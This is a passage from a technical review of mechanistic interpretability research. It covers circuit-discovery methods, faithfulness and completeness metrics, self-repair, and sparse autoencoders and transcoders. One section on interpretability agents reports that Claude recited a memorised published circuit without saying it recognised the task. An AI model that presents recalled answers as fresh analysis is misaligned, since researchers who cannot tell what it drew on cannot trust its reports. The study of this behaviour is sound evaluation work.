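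They also trained a model to contain a known circuit for indirect objects, so that they could check each method's ranking of edges against it. A perfect score was 1, and random edges scored 0.44. Plain EAP scored 0.73, EAP-IG 0.71 and true patching 0.28, so the method that best reproduced behaviour elsewhere was not the best at finding the mechanism in this model. The test used a single artificial model, but it was the only part of the comparison with a known correct answer.

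*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports further gains from a competition later that year. One team averaged several versions of EAP with a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. On indirect objects in GPT-2 small, this raised the performance ratio from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. Averaged across sizes, such circuits have more than twice the faithfulness of the complete model because they leave out parts like the negative name movers, so they identify helpful parts well but describe GPT-2 poorly. Another team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of prompts. It got some of the best scores for distance but did much worse than EAP-IG on multiple choice in Llama.

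### Faster searches and smaller groups

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, which finds circuits without interventions. The method records a model's activations on many inputs and predicts each activation as a weighted sum of earlier ones. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, and the remaining weights become the circuit's edges. On 17 small models with known circuits, CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors per circuit, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG, and took a third of the time.

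The saving has a drawback, because regression finds activations that vary together whether or not one affects the other. When Yin and colleagues applied CircuitLasso to features from sparse autoencoders, the graph connected a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". They call this link spurious and attribute it to sentences in which the two occur together. CircuitLasso is probably most useful for proposing edges to test by patching.

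Tan and colleagues try to avoid running a new circuit search for each model. They train a second network on models whose circuits are known, then use it to predict the circuits of models it has not seen. On 16 such models, its median score for ranking the edges was 0.946 out of 1. All 16 models were artificial, and nobody has a set of real language models with known circuits to train the network on.

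All these methods average over a set of prompts and return one circuit, which assumes that the model processes the prompts in the same way. If it doesn't, a faster search won't help. Rai and colleagues tested this assumption by varying the wording, length or subject matter of four tasks and finding a circuit for each version. They then checked whether each circuit also worked on the other versions. Of 136 pairs of versions, only 43 had circuits that each worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in seven neither did.

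Rai and colleagues examined the most famous circuit by varying the indirect-object task, for example by adding a third person or replacing the names with single letters. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs they tested transferred both ways. The heads that Wang and colleagues found may explain their 15 templates well but be only part of how the model identifies indirect objects.

Rai and colleagues' remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, computes EAP-IG scores for each prompt separately, groups prompts with similar scores and finds a circuit for each group. For pairs where neither circuit had transferred, the grouping mostly separated the two versions without labels for the prompts. For the other pairs, it was often no more informative than splitting the prompts at random. The method can suggest that a model uses two mechanisms for one task, but researchers still have to work out what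 they are.

### Which behaviours have circuits?

The table lists some of the behaviours for which researchers have published circuits. They measured success in different ways, so the last column cannot be used to rank the circuits.

| Behaviour | Model | Unit | Circuit size | Recovered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | attention heads | 26 of 144 | 87% of the logit difference | Wang and colleagues |
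| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | edges | 68 of about 32,000 | all five component types found by hand | Conmy and colleagues |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | edges | 1–2% (target) | at least 85% of performance (target) | Hanna and colleagues |
| Docstrings | four-layer model without MLPs | edges | – | a close match to the hand-found circuit, with a suitable score | Conmy and colleagues |
| Copying a repeated sequence | GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | edges | 5% | circuits worked on all versions tried | Rai and colleagues |
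| Which object is in which box | Llama 3.1 8B | edges | 5% | 60% of the logit difference | Rai and colleagues |

In the docstring task, a small model is given a Python function and the start of its documentation, and predicts the name of the next parameter. In the subject-verb agreement task, GPT-2 small continues "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are".

The prompts for these behaviours are short and come from templates, and the answer is usually a single token, so researchers can measure success as a difference between two logits or probabilities. Each behaviour also has an obvious contrasting input. Changing "keys" to "key" switches the verb from plural to singular, and changing the start year to 01 removes the reason to prefer a late end year. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a 2026 study of GPT-2 small's mistakes, returned to indirect objects for similar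 reasons, since answers are easy to score and the templates vary in controlled ways.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that circuit discovery has largely been confined to a few standard tasks because matched pairs are hard to construct. Their software library offers 13 discovery methods, seven of which they had validated only on GPT-2 and the task of identifying indirect objects. Matched pairs are hard to write for summaries or conversations because many answers are acceptable and changing one word may have no specific effect.

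Even when the answers are multiple-choice, a circuit may leave out the knowledge needed to choose between them. For Llama 3.1, the best distance in Mueller and colleagues' original comparison was 0.01 on indirect objects but 0.18 on the harder science questions. The contrasting inputs for those questions change the letters or the order of the answers. Patching then finds the parts of the model that connect an answer to its letter, but it can miss the scientific knowledge needed to choose that answer, because that knowledge can be the same in both runs.

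## 2022-2026: Whether a discovered circuit is the real mechanism

A circuit-discovery method returns a graph whether or not the model really computes its answer that way. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three criteria for judging their indirect-object circuit. A faithful circuit performs the task as well as the whole model, a complete one contains every part the model uses for the task, and a minimal one contains nothing irrelevant. Researchers have since turned these into formulas in several ways. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, score faithfulness as Mueller and colleagues do, by (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty), where "empty" is the model with everything ablated. Their completeness score ablates the circuit instead of everything outside it:

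completeness = (circuit ablated − empty) / (full model − empty)

A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name. For minimality, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, measure how much each edge matters:

effect of an edge = average of |circuit's score − circuit's score without the edge|

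In an invented example, a model's logit difference is 4.0 when the model is intact and 0.5 when all its heads are ablated. Head A adds 2.8 and head C adds 0.7. Head B is a backup that adds nothing while A works and 0.7 when A is ablated. If the proposed circuit is A alone, the circuit's logit difference is 0.5 + 2.8 = 3.3, and ablating A from the full model leaves 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.9. The circuit's faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, and its completeness is (1.9 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.4.

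| Circuit | Circuit alone | Circuit ablated | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A and C | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| A, B and C | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A circuit containing only A and C is perfectly faithful but leaves out the backup, B. Adding B makes the circuit complete, but B would seem unnecessary in a test that removes one part at a time, because removing it changes nothing while A is present. Wang and colleagues addressed this by searching over sets of parts to remove, since B matters once A is gone. Their circuit did much better than a simpler one that was also faithful, but it failed their hardest tests.

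### Testing what the parts mean

These scores depend only on which parts are in the circuit, so a researcher could mislabel every head and get the same scores. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the labels too. The researcher states what quantity each part represents, then replaces the part's activation with the one it has on another input where that quantity has the same value. Parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant can take their activations from any input. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

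In the exclusive-or network, the correct label for the AND neuron is "both bits on". Under this label, the neuron's value on (1,0) can be swapped for its value on (0,0) or (0,1), which is also 0, so the output stays correct. If someone instead labels the neuron "x1 is on", its value on (1,1) can be swapped for its value on (1,0), which is 0, and the output becomes 2 instead of 0. Its value on (1,0) can also be swapped for its value on (1,1), and the output becomes −1 instead of 1. Random swaps under this label make the network wrong a quarter of the time, so the label fails even though the circuit is perfectly faithful.

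The full method makes these swaps separately on every path from input to output. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the method is often impractical, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024). Most researchers have therefore relied on faithfulness alone.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

Miller and colleagues compared the ablation methods in seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then varied the method on the indirect-object circuit. The circuit's original score was 87 per cent, but ablating individual edges instead of whole heads gave a median well over 100 per cent. This version arguably fits the original claim best, because Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of edges at particular words. Ablating at every word lowered the score, and some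 combinations of methods made it negative.

Even the order of the arithmetic affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 1.65 / 2.05, or 80 per cent. Averaging the two prompts' percentages gives (75 + 300) / 2, or 188 per cent. On a few real prompts, Miller and colleagues got scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, which is a more serious problem than the choice of formula.

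Some of the variation depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose mechanism was known because other researchers had compiled it from a program. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens. Replacing this signal with zero breaks the model, but replacing it with the signal from another input of the same length changes nothing, because the positions are the same. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, so their algorithms, which used replacements from other inputs, appeared to miss it. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit that matched the ablation method and adapted all three algorithms to ablate edges, each algorithm recovered the circuit perfectly.

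A faithfulness score therefore means little unless researchers state which ablation they used. Later work on decomposing weights uses a stricter standard, adversarial ablation, which searches for the most damaging replacements.

### Published circuits under stricter tests

Shi and colleagues applied three statistical tests to six circuits. Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to be about equally likely to score higher on a random example. Independence requires the scores of the model with the circuit removed to be unrelated to those of the full model. Minimality requires every edge in the circuit to matter more than edges added at random.

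| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models compiled from programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstrings | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect objects | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

Equivalence is a very demanding test. A circuit that recovered 99 per cent of the model's score on every example would lose every comparison and fail. Failure shows that the circuit is imperfect, which its discoverers usually admit, but not that they found the wrong parts. Shi and colleagues stress that the published circuits are far from random. The failures on minimality are more informative because they point to unnecessary edges. In two of the circuits, removing 20 per cent of the edges had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

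### When other parts compensate

McGrath and colleagues gave self-repair its popular name, the Hydra effect, in 2023. When they ablated part of a language model, later parts changed their contributions and made up for some of the loss. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small do the same. Self-repair makes ablation underestimate what a part normally does. In the invented model, head A adds 2.8 to the logit difference, but ablating it lowers the difference by only 2.1.

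Patching a component can understate its effect if a backup takes over. Philosophers of causation illustrate the same problem with two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have. To show that her throw mattered, they hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to a language model by holding later components at their original activations while they patch an earlier one. In GPT-2 small, ordinary patching wrongly gave the name movers a smaller effect (0.14) than their backups (0.74). With later components held fixed, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

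Researchers usually don't know in advance which components to pin, and testing every combination would take far too long. JuntaLearner, the method in the October 2026 paper, gives each attention head a trainable score and repeatedly draws sets of heads, with high-scoring heads more likely to be chosen. It patches all the heads in a set at once, optionally pins some later heads, and raises the scores of heads in sets that have a large effect. The sets start large, to catch heads that matter only in combination, and then shrink.

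Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in each of three models. The table shows scores averaged over circuits of different sizes, with extra weight for small ones, and higher scores are better. The last column subtracts the damage that removing a circuit does to other tasks.

| Method | Damage when circuit is removed | Faithfulness | Damage specific to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
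| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, head by head | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner clearly beats the gradient estimates but hardly improves on exact patching of one head at a time. Choosing the best setting for each task raised its scores to 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54, though choosing settings by the score itself overstates how well the method performs. Pinning all the eligible later heads lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it made the damage more specific to the task but lowered the other two scores. Starting with large sets helped on all three models, so most of the benefit seems to come from patching heads together. The method is also faster on large models. On Llama 3.1 8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching.

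### Patches that wake a dormant pathway

A patch can also produce an effect through parts that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned of this in 2023 for patches that change activations along a single direction. Take a network that outputs its input x and has three hidden units:

- The first copies x but has an output weight of 0.
- The second is 0 on every real input and has an output weight of 2.
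- The third copies x and has an output weight of 1.

Normally, only the third unit contributes to the output. Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 0 and patches in its activations from x = 1, but only along the diagonal between the first two units. On x = 1, these units have activations (1, 0), whose projection onto the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5). The patch therefore sets both units to 0.5, and the output becomes 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, the same as for x = 1. The researcher would conclude that the network carries x along this direction, but the patch changed the output by activating a unit that is otherwise inactive. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion.

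Defenders of a popular method for finding such directions replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the model, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) recount in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. That is a fair answer if the goal is to steer a model, but not if the goal is to learn how the model works without intervention.

### How many explanations pass?

Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual criteria identify a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, then tested every possible subgraph. Of these, 85 computed exclusive-or perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. For each of these circuits, they then counted the ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, consistently with the neurons feeding into it. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, 45,543 in total.

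They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms and searching for neurons that behaved like their intermediate steps under patching:

- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Across many networks, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

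Part of this abundance comes from a lenient criterion, under which a circuit passed if it gave the right answers by itself, even if the network still worked without it. A network with six hidden neurons for a task that two can do may well compute the answer more than once, and a completeness test would reject a circuit that left out one of the copies. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it excludes. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a quite different explanation.

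Several explanations can also be true together if they describe one computation at different levels of detail. In the hand-built exclusive-or network, the count neuron can be read as "number of ones" or, more coarsely, as "at least one bit on". Both readings give the right output for all four inputs, but they differ on the effect of ablating the AND neuron. For the input (1,1), the finer reading then predicts an output of 2 and the coarser one predicts 1. The actual output is 2, so the finer reading predicts better, but the coarser one is still a compatible, less detailed description of the same computation.

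Méloux and colleagues anticipated this reply and compared only explanations of the same behaviour at the same level, that of logic gates. Their two algorithms differ at that level, since the first computes a OR b and a AND b, while the second computes "only a" and "only b". A difference in level of detail therefore can't explain why both pass. Redundancy might, because a network with spare neurons could compute both sets of gates, and each explanation would then be true of only part of the mechanism.

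### Seventy-five circuits for one task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in real language models. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and a simple copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more words and the first five again, then must produce the target. The researchers drew the words either from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. For each model, they ran ACDC on three samples from each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits in total.

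In the largest model, most of the difference between circuits from different bands came from the instability of the search. Two such circuits shared on average 37 per cent of the edges found in either, compared with 38 per cent for two circuits from the same band. Edges found in only one condition were not specialised for it. Adding them to the edges common to all five conditions improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the condition they came from.

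A core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The stricter core, found in all five, recovered only 14 to 71 per cent, with the lowest figure in the largest model. When several routes would each suffice, ACDC keeps different ones on different runs, and a route it drops even once is excluded from the stricter core.

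In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92 per cent on the more common words, while circuits from the common bands scored 72 per cent on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement again found broad transfer between circuits with different edges, but the imbalance was reversed in four of the five models.

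High transfer is evidence of a shared mechanism only if the test can also detect different mechanisms. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. Ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. By this standard, some of the prompt variants that Rai and colleagues compared probably use different mechanisms, because their circuits often failed to transfer.

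The copying circuits can also be used to test whether different graphs describe one computation at different levels. The circuits mostly share the same attention heads. The shared core contains most of the previous-token and induction heads, including all 25 heads in the largest model that show the induction pattern of attention. Swapping internal activations between bands also made the output follow the swapped-in target at least 94 per cent of the time in models of 160 million parameters or more. One mechanism therefore seems to underlie all the circuits. But the graphs are all at the same level, that of edges, and they list different edges, so none of them can be the only correct list.

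Whether a circuit is evaluated by component or by connection also affects its score. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. In the largest model, this looser evaluation raised the accuracy of the strict core by 85 percentage points, to nearly that of the full model. A published diagram usually implies claims about both the components and the particular connections between them, but the higher accuracy only supports the claim that the components are enough for the task.

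### Checking AI agents against published circuits

Researchers have begun to use AI agents to work out what the parts of a circuit do, and they can test an agent by checking whether it reproduces a published analysis. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components of six known circuits and let it design its own patching experiments. Its explanations came fairly close to those of the human experts, but so did those of a simpler system that received one fixed batch of results and could not run further experiments.

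When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without any experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number and described their roles. It had memorised the published answer, although it never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. The researchers confirmed memorisation only for this circuit, but Claude could also guess a plausible algorithm for tracking which object is in which box.

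To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Performance hardly changed until more than about 70 per cent of the results were scrambled, then fell sharply. The agent was therefore also using the evidence, though memory may have helped it cope with moderate noise.

The published answers are not always reliable either. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. As an alternative to expert answers, Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights of pairs of heads, reasoning that heads with the same function should be interchangeable. They scored each grouping of heads by whether swaps within a group changed the output less than swaps between groups. The experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and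 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.28 to −0.18 for random groupings. An agent that recites a paper's groupings can pass this test only if the heads within each group are interchangeable, but the test checks only how the heads are grouped, not whether their functions are described correctly.

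## 2022-2025: Overlapping features and the dictionaries built to separate them

A circuit is hard to interpret when each of its nodes responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In 2020, Olah and colleagues had proposed superposition as the explanation for such neurons, but nobody had clearly shown that training produces it until *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) did so in networks small enough to analyse on paper.

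### Three features in two dimensions

Their networks compress a list of features x into a shorter vector h and then try to recover the list:

- h = Wx
- recovered x = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, with more weight on the more important features.

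The best way to fit three equally important and equally rare features into two dimensions is to point their directions at the corners of an equilateral triangle. With directions of length 1 and no bias, these are d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and d3 = (−0.5, −0.87). Any two have a dot product of −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by half its own value, an effect called interference.

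| Active features | h | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| first and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When only one feature is active, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. Errors arise only when features coincide. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always guess the average for the third. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average errors are then:

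- triangle: 1.5p² + 1.5p³
- two features kept, one dropped: p(1 − p)

If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, the triangle's error is 0.004 and the alternative's is 0.048. The two errors are equal when each feature is active a third of the time, and at 50 per cent the triangle's is larger, at 0.56 compared with 0.25. Without the ReLU, even a single active feature would cause an error of 0.5, and the triangle would never do better than the alternative.

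Elhage and colleagues saw the same shift when they trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, which fits the earlier guess that cars and dogs can share neurons because they rarely appear in the same place.

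The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a large network's residual stream, with thousands of dimensions, could represent far more features than it has dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues were very unsure how much of their toy-model results would apply to real networks.

Bricken and colleagues tried to give each neuron a single meaning by training a model in which few neurons are active at once, but the neurons still had several meanings. They explained why with a model that has one on-off neuron and must predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next. If the neuron fires only before the first token, the model predicts that token with certainty and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires before either of the first two tokens, the model always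 splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The model therefore predicts better when its neuron has two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition. The team decided to leave the model unchanged and separate its features after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, a sparse autoencoder computes:

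- encoder: fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)
- decoder: reconstruction = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ
- loss: ‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The encoder computes how active each feature is. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ, which has length 1, by that activation and adds up the results. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses.

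The triangle shows why the penalty is necessary. Its three directions add up to zero, so the vector (1, 0) equals both d1 and 1.5 d1 + 0.5 d2 + 0.5 d3. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is λ for the first and 2.5λ for the second, so training favours the first, which has a single active feature. The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly too small. With λ = 0.2, the loss for this vector is lowest when the feature's activation is 0.9 instead of 1.

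### From neurons to learned features

Bricken and colleagues trained such dictionaries on 8 billion activation vectors from their model's 512 MLP neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the team studied one with 4,096 most closely. One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron with the most similar activations to the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

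To compare typical features with typical neurons, one of the researchers scored a sample of both without knowing which was which. He judged weak activations separately from strong ones, because many neurons seem to have one meaning if you look only at their strongest examples. The median score was 12 for features, meaning he had a confident and consistent explanation, and 0 for neurons, meaning he could not form a hypothesis. A single rater from the team is weak evidence, but an automated test also favoured features. Anthropic's model Claude read an explanation of each feature or neuron and judged which tokens that feature or neuron would make more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, while guessing would score 50 per cent.

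The dictionary might have picked up patterns in the text that the model did not use. To check this, the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained another dictionary on the result. Many of its features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied dictionary learning to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. Some features were abstract, such as one that responded to bugs in several programming languages but not to misspellings in English prose. When the researchers raised this feature's activation on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they set it to a large negative value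 on faulty code, the model gave the output that the corrected code would have produced. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated randomly chosen features as more interpretable and more specific than randomly chosen neurons.

### Features as the nodes of a circuit

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues built circuits from such features. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Each activation vector equals its autoencoder's reconstruction plus an error term, whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. The team used both features and error terms as nodes, so the graph still accounts for the whole computation. They estimated each node's effect with integrated gradients, as in EAP-IG, and kept the nodes with the largest effects.

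On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 of these nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. This comparison favors the features because one error node can carry as much information as many neurons, and in 2026 Arora and colleagues argued that circuits made of neurons can be sparse too. Still, paid raters found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. In sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. Others detect the start of the inserted clause, and the model uses them to carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where it predicts the main verb. The circuit that the researchers annotated by hand had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

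They also used a circuit to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They looked at the text that activated each of the 67 features in its circuit and ablated 55 that they judged irrelevant to the task, such as features that promote words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

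| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender (ideal: 50%) | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then trained further on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

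The people choosing the features never saw a labeled biography of a male nurse or female professor, yet the edited classifier did nearly as well as one trained on balanced data. The circuit was useful here, and choosing neurons by hand was impractical because hardly any were interpretable. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, which weakens the experiment as evidence that the task needed a circuit.

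### Replacing the MLP layer

Sparse autoencoders describe the activations before and after an MLP layer but not how the layer turns one into the other. A feature's effect on a later feature may pass through many neurons and depends on which of them are active. Patching might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature on one prompt, but not whether it always does or whether English surnames do the same.

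Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the layer itself. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − transcoder(x)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Each feature has an encoder direction, which it reads from the residual stream, and a decoder direction, which it writes back. The direct effect of one feature on another in a later layer is then a simple product:

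contribution = earlier feature's activation × (its decoder direction · later feature's encoder direction)

If the dot product, which is the weight between two features, is 0.5 and the earlier feature's activation is 3, the earlier feature contributes 1.5 to the later one. When the earlier feature is inactive, it contributes nothing, but the weight is still 0.5. Because the weight doesn't depend on the prompt, a researcher can list a feature's strongest connections without running the model on any text.

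To test this, the researchers tried to explain features in GPT-2 small without seeing the text that activated them. For one feature, they traced strong connections to earlier features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket, and guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations. They then checked the text that activated it most strongly, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is a better test than explaining a feature after seeing its examples, because a researcher who knows the answer can easily find connections to support it.

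They also returned to the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a range of years with a later year. A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the performance, while matching that result with neurons took many more of them. But adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, and even the full transcoder did not match the original layer. Transcoders also leave attention weights unexplained, and because they are trained only to match the MLP's outputs, they might compute those outputs by different steps. Researchers later developed cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers, to trace single prompts through large models.

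### What the dictionaries leave out

An error node keeps the arithmetic correct but doesn't explain any of the computation. In the Pythia dictionaries, the errors accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations, and removing the residual-stream errors from the circuits severely disrupted the model. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in Claude's activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained.

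A sparse autoencoder may reconstruct activations well but use the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four designs on synthetic data whose true features were known. Three explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. Synthetic data may differ from a language model's activations in important ways, but the same test can't be run on a real model because its true features are unknown.

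Coverage also depends on how often a concept appears in the text. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. A model can also represent a rare concept by combining common features, so it may know a concept that has no feature of its own in the dictionary. Still, a dictionary is unlikely to have a feature for any particular minor athlete, which matters for circuits meant to explain how a model recalls facts.

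### Features that split or absorb one another

Larger dictionaries also divide up concepts that smaller ones treat as one, which researchers call feature splitting.

| Features in the dictionary | Features for San Francisco | Features that never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| about 1 million | 1 | 2% |
| about 4 million | 2 | 35% |
| about 34 million | 11 | 65% |

Bricken and colleagues regarded splitting as fairly harmless, since a small dictionary would summarize a larger one. Some of the finer features are informative. Their smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger one had three, including one for strings that decoded to readable text. But splitting makes the number of nodes in a circuit depend partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

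Absorption is more misleading. Suppose a model represents "Californian city" and "San Francisco" by perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present whenever a text mentions San Francisco. A dictionary with one feature for each would need two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them could reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a San Francisco feature that has absorbed the general one, and the "Californian city" feature stays off for San Francisco. Someone reading the circuit would wrongly conclude that the model did not represent San Francisco as a Californian city. The Arabic-script feature had gaps that look similar. It did not respond to the prefix "al-" in several places, and another Arabic-script feature was active in exactly those places.

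One way to address absorption is to train small dictionaries inside larger ones, as in Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which are named after Russian nesting dolls. The smallest dictionary must reconstruct the activations by itself, so its general features can't leave gaps for more specific features in the larger dictionaries to fill. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind thought this had made substantial progress on absorption, but they had come to doubt that all the problems with sparse autoencoders could be solved.

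### Google DeepMind's negative results

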